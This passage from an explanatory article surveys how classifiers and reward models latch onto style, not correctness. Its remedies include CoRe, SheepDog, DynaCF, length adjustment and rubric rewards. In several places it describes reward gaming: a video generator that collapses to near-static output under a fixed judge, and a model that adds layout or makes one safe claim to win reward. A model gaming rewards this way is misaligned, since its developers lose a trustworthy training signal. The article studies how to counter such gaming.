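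Retracted papers are another obvious choice, but the text may not show why a paper was retracted, since invented measurements can read just like real ones. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. A small classifier is unlikely to do better by judging substance, and it may rely on a surface marker instead. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counted 12 words associated with language models in titles and abstracts. In 2024, 15.8% of retracted papers used at least one of them, compared with 8.1% of published papers. The researchers treat this link as a hypothesis to investigate, since retractions are rare and have many causes, but a classifier could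 use the correlation whatever its cause.

### CoRe: showing the judge real but poor examples

The same idea can improve a discriminator reward. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) used it to train a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. They first showed that with a fixed judge, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 training steps, while a score for the amount of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28.

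Retraining the judge on real and generated videos would keep it up to date, but it could still separate them by some trivial flaw in the generated ones. The generator would then learn to look real, and plenty of real videos are bad. CoRe therefore also gives the judge genuine videos that are poor in the relevant respect, such as ones with no movement or unstable movement. If ℓ is the judge's score, x⁺ a good real video, x⁻ a poor real one and g a generated one, the judge minimises

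E[softplus(ℓ(g) − ℓ(x⁺))] + 0.5 × E[softplus(ℓ(x⁻) − ℓ(x⁺))],

where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative. The first term pushes good real videos above generated ones. The second pushes them above poor real ones, which the judge can't do by detecting that a video is real. The second term also remains informative when the generated videos have become indistinguishable from real ones.

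The full method raised the generator's total score on VBench, a video benchmark, from 83.96 to 84.92, and its movement score from 68 to 87. The videos' subjects became slightly less consistent from frame to frame. Small differences may be unreliable, because the paper gives two values for the image quality of the fixed-judge run at step 500, 67.1 and 60.0.

It is also unclear how much the poor real videos contributed. CoRe retrains the judge, pulls the generated videos' internal features towards those of good real videos, and stops rewarding a generated video once it scores as high as its real counterpart. When the researchers left out the last two measures, the generator improved briefly and then collapsed into nearly static videos, with a movement score below 20. They say these runs differed from CoRe only in the generator's objective, which implies that the three-way loss alone did not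 prevent the collapse.

The same loss formula would work for text. The good and poor examples would be an expert's correct and flawed answers to the same question, and g would be the model's own answer. But a video that doesn't move is easy to recognise, whereas a false explanation of lift may differ from a true one by three words. The second term can teach a judge to look for such errors only if the judge can detect them. The flawed answers must also not have a distinctive style, or the judge will learn to recognise that style instead of the errors.

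### Rewriting everything into one register

A developer can instead remove style from the text before classifying it. A language model rewrites every document, for example as plain prose without headings, and the developer trains and runs the classifier only on the rewrites.

The simplest remedy is to delete the source's name. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a controlled study by Howell and colleagues in which a small ChatGPT model gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions. Since only the institution differed, removing its name would remove the effect.

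A full rewrite is an incomplete remedy, since Mansour and Heckel's classifier could still tell two web collections apart better than chance after rewriting. Rewriting also takes a lot of compute. At the rate Maini and colleagues reported, rewriting 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.4 million GPU hours, compared with the MiniCPM Team's estimate of 6,000 for scoring the same amount with a neural classifier. A developer could still use it on pages close to the cut-off, or on a model's answers during reward training. And if the rewriter corrects a page's mistakes, the score given to the original page will reflect those corrections.

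Training a classifier on several registers avoids having to rewrite each new document. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, trained fake-news detectors this way. They first had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. On LUN, one of their three datasets, the rewriting lowered a RoBERTa detector's F1 score from 82 to 52.

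Their own detector, SheepDog, also uses RoBERTa but trains on three versions of each article: the original, a rewrite in a neutral or professional tone, and a rewrite in a sensational or emotional one. Part of its loss penalises any difference between the prediction for the original and the predictions for the rewrites. SheepDog also learns to predict the reasons a language model gives for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources.

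| F1 score | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original articles | 87.4 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, disguised articles | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog, original articles | 88.4 | 75.8 | 93.0 |
| SheepDog, disguised articles | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

Nearly all of SheepDog's improvement came from the rewrites. On the disguised LUN articles, it scored 53.3 without the rewrites and 84.8 without the reasons. SheepDog also did better on LUN's original articles, probably because the test articles come from sites absent from the training data, so the house styles RoBERTa had learned didn't help.

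GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the disguised test articles, however, so another model's disguises might fool the detector more often. The training also makes predictions insensitive only to tone. A rewrite keeps the article's topic, so a detector could still associate certain topics with fake news without checking any claims.

### Giving less weight to style-sensitive examples

Reward models, which learn from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, allow a similar intervention. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used counterfactual versions of the preferred answers to find the pairs in which style mattered most. For each pair, let m be the preferred answer's lead in score over the rejected one. Fixed rules then remove headings, repetition, filler or overconfident phrasing from the preferred answer, which gives a new lead m′. The pair's sensitivity is

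s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of versions for which m′ < 0),

where μ sets an extra penalty for reversing the preference. The pair's weight in training is 1 − s, with a minimum of 0.1. If an answer leads by 0.6 and removing its headings cuts the lead to 0.2, the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

An edited chat answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, a code answer 75% and a mathematics answer 85%. Edits to mathematics and code must also keep every number. If no edited version meets these requirements, the pair keeps its full weight. Token overlap is a crude test of meaning, since deleting "not" from a long answer would hardly change the overlap, but fixed rules are less likely to introduce such errors than a free rewrite by a language model.

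The researchers tested DynaCF on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons pair a correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. Accuracy on these rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. On the easy comparisons, where style favours the correct answer, accuracy hardly changed. Training with DynaCF used about 12% more computing resources. The gain is useful, but the smaller model still gets half of the hard comparisons wrong, so reducing the weight of misleading examples doesn't teach it to recognise errors.

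When the researchers calculated the weights once, before training, accuracy on the hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned to rely on style, so its sensitivities are a poor guide to which pairs will later mislead it. A developer therefore can't use this method to clean a dataset once and then reuse the weights.

DynaCF also did slightly worse when the edited answers served as extra training pairs. This seems to conflict with SheepDog's success, but the two methods use rewrites differently. SheepDog pairs every article, real or fake, with a sober and a sensational version, so that tone can't predict the label. DynaCF edits only the preferred answers, so its extra pairs would leave any misleading style in the rejected answers unchanged.

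### Adjusting the score for length

When the developer already knows which marker is causing trouble, a statistical adjustment is simpler. For length, the developer estimates b, the number of points that a doubling in length adds to the score, and subtracts it:

adjusted score = s − b × log₂(length / reference length).

Estimating b is difficult. In an invented example, an answer of 300 tokens scores 2.0 and one of 600 tokens scores 2.6. A regression across many answers gives b = 0.5, which reduces the longer answer's lead from 0.6 to 0.1. But longer answers may also explain more, and b would then include the value of those explanations. If the developer instead pads and trims answers without changing their claims, and finds that doubling the length adds only 0.2, the longer answer keeps a lead of 0.4. This adjustment removes the effect of padding but not of the extra content.

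One adjustment may not be enough, as Nait Saada and colleagues found with their filter. Even after a complete adjustment for length, a classifier can still use other markers, such as the punctuation habits in Lipka and Stein's articles.

### Replacing resemblance with explicit checks

All of the remedies so far keep a score learned from labels or preferences. The alternative is to check a text's claims rather than which source it resembles. A checker would reject the claim that both airstreams reach the back of a wing at the same time, however it is worded, because measurements contradict it. This works well where answers are easy to verify. In Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiments, an answer checker produced a more accurate model than their critic did. For open questions, the developer needs reliable references and must also reward completeness, or a model could score perfectly by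 making one safe claim.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular question, offer a compromise when no answer key exists. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a student model with 4 billion parameters this way, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher. For each question:

1. The teacher model reads four of its own answers and eight of the student's, and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria that reflect what the student's answers lack.
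2. The teacher model checks each student answer against each criterion, without seeing its own answers or being told who wrote the one it is checking.
3. The student's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

One problem was to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd. A student answer that had coherent reasoning but lacked the general proof met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, for a reward of 0.77. Another answer contained a made-up derivation and a guess of 337. It earned only the 5 points for stating a final answer, for a reward of 0.23. When a judge gave each answer a single overall score, the two were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

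The researchers compared this reward with the jointly trained discriminator from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* and with a single overall score from the teacher. AIME and HMMT are math competitions, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.2% | 20.8% | 7.1% | 35.7% |
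| Discriminator | 27.5% | 23.3% | 14.1% | 36.0% |
| Teacher's overall score | 62.5% | 56.6% | 38.8% | 36.3% |
| Rubric | 65.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 36.5% |

On the mathematics tests, most of the advantage over the discriminator came from having GPT-5.2 judge the quality of the answers, even without a rubric. The rubric added 2 to 3 points. The judges also differed in mathematical ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rubrics over resemblance. On the science questions, none of the rewards made much difference.

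Two other results relate more directly to style. When the checker could see who had written each answer, the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, which suggests that the source label biased its verdicts. When the criteria came from one teacher answer instead of four, the score fell to 47.1%. A single answer contains arbitrary choices of method, and a rubric based on it can penalise a student for solving the problem another way.

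In a separate analysis with an open teacher model, the researchers measured how well different signals separated correct from incorrect student answers. The rubric reward had an AUROC of 0.90. The probability that the teacher assigned to the answer had an AUROC of 0.35, worse than chance, so answers that looked more like the teacher's own were more likely to be wrong. Yet training the student on the teacher's word-by-word probabilities raised its AIME 2024 score from 24.2% to 47.9%. Evidently, a signal that ranks finished answers badly can still help a student learn useful intermediate steps.

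Rubrics can reintroduce the style confound if their criteria describe form. The guess of 337 received its five points under a criterion that required only an explicit final answer. The teacher model also both wrote and checked the criteria, so an error that appears in its own answers may enter the criteria and go unnoticed in the check. Hong and colleagues leave open-ended tasks, where criteria are harder to verify, to future work.

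### The cost of ignoring style

When style correlates with correctness, removing style discards evidence. In the version of the invented example where 90% of the web collection's formal texts are correct, a filter that detects only formality makes a selection that is 90% correct. If the developer rewrites every text into one register and the filter still can't detect errors, its selection is only 70% correct, like the whole collection, so removing the style confound has made the training data worse.

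Removing a marker does less harm when the classifier can judge content, because the content supplies much of the same information. Before removing one, a developer can have someone check the accuracy of a few hundred texts from the collection to be filtered, some with the marker and some without. If both groups are equally accurate, ignoring the marker does no harm.

The case for removing style is stronger for a reward than for a filter. A careful layout on an existing web page may indicate a careful author, but a model in training can add the same layout to any answer, right or wrong.
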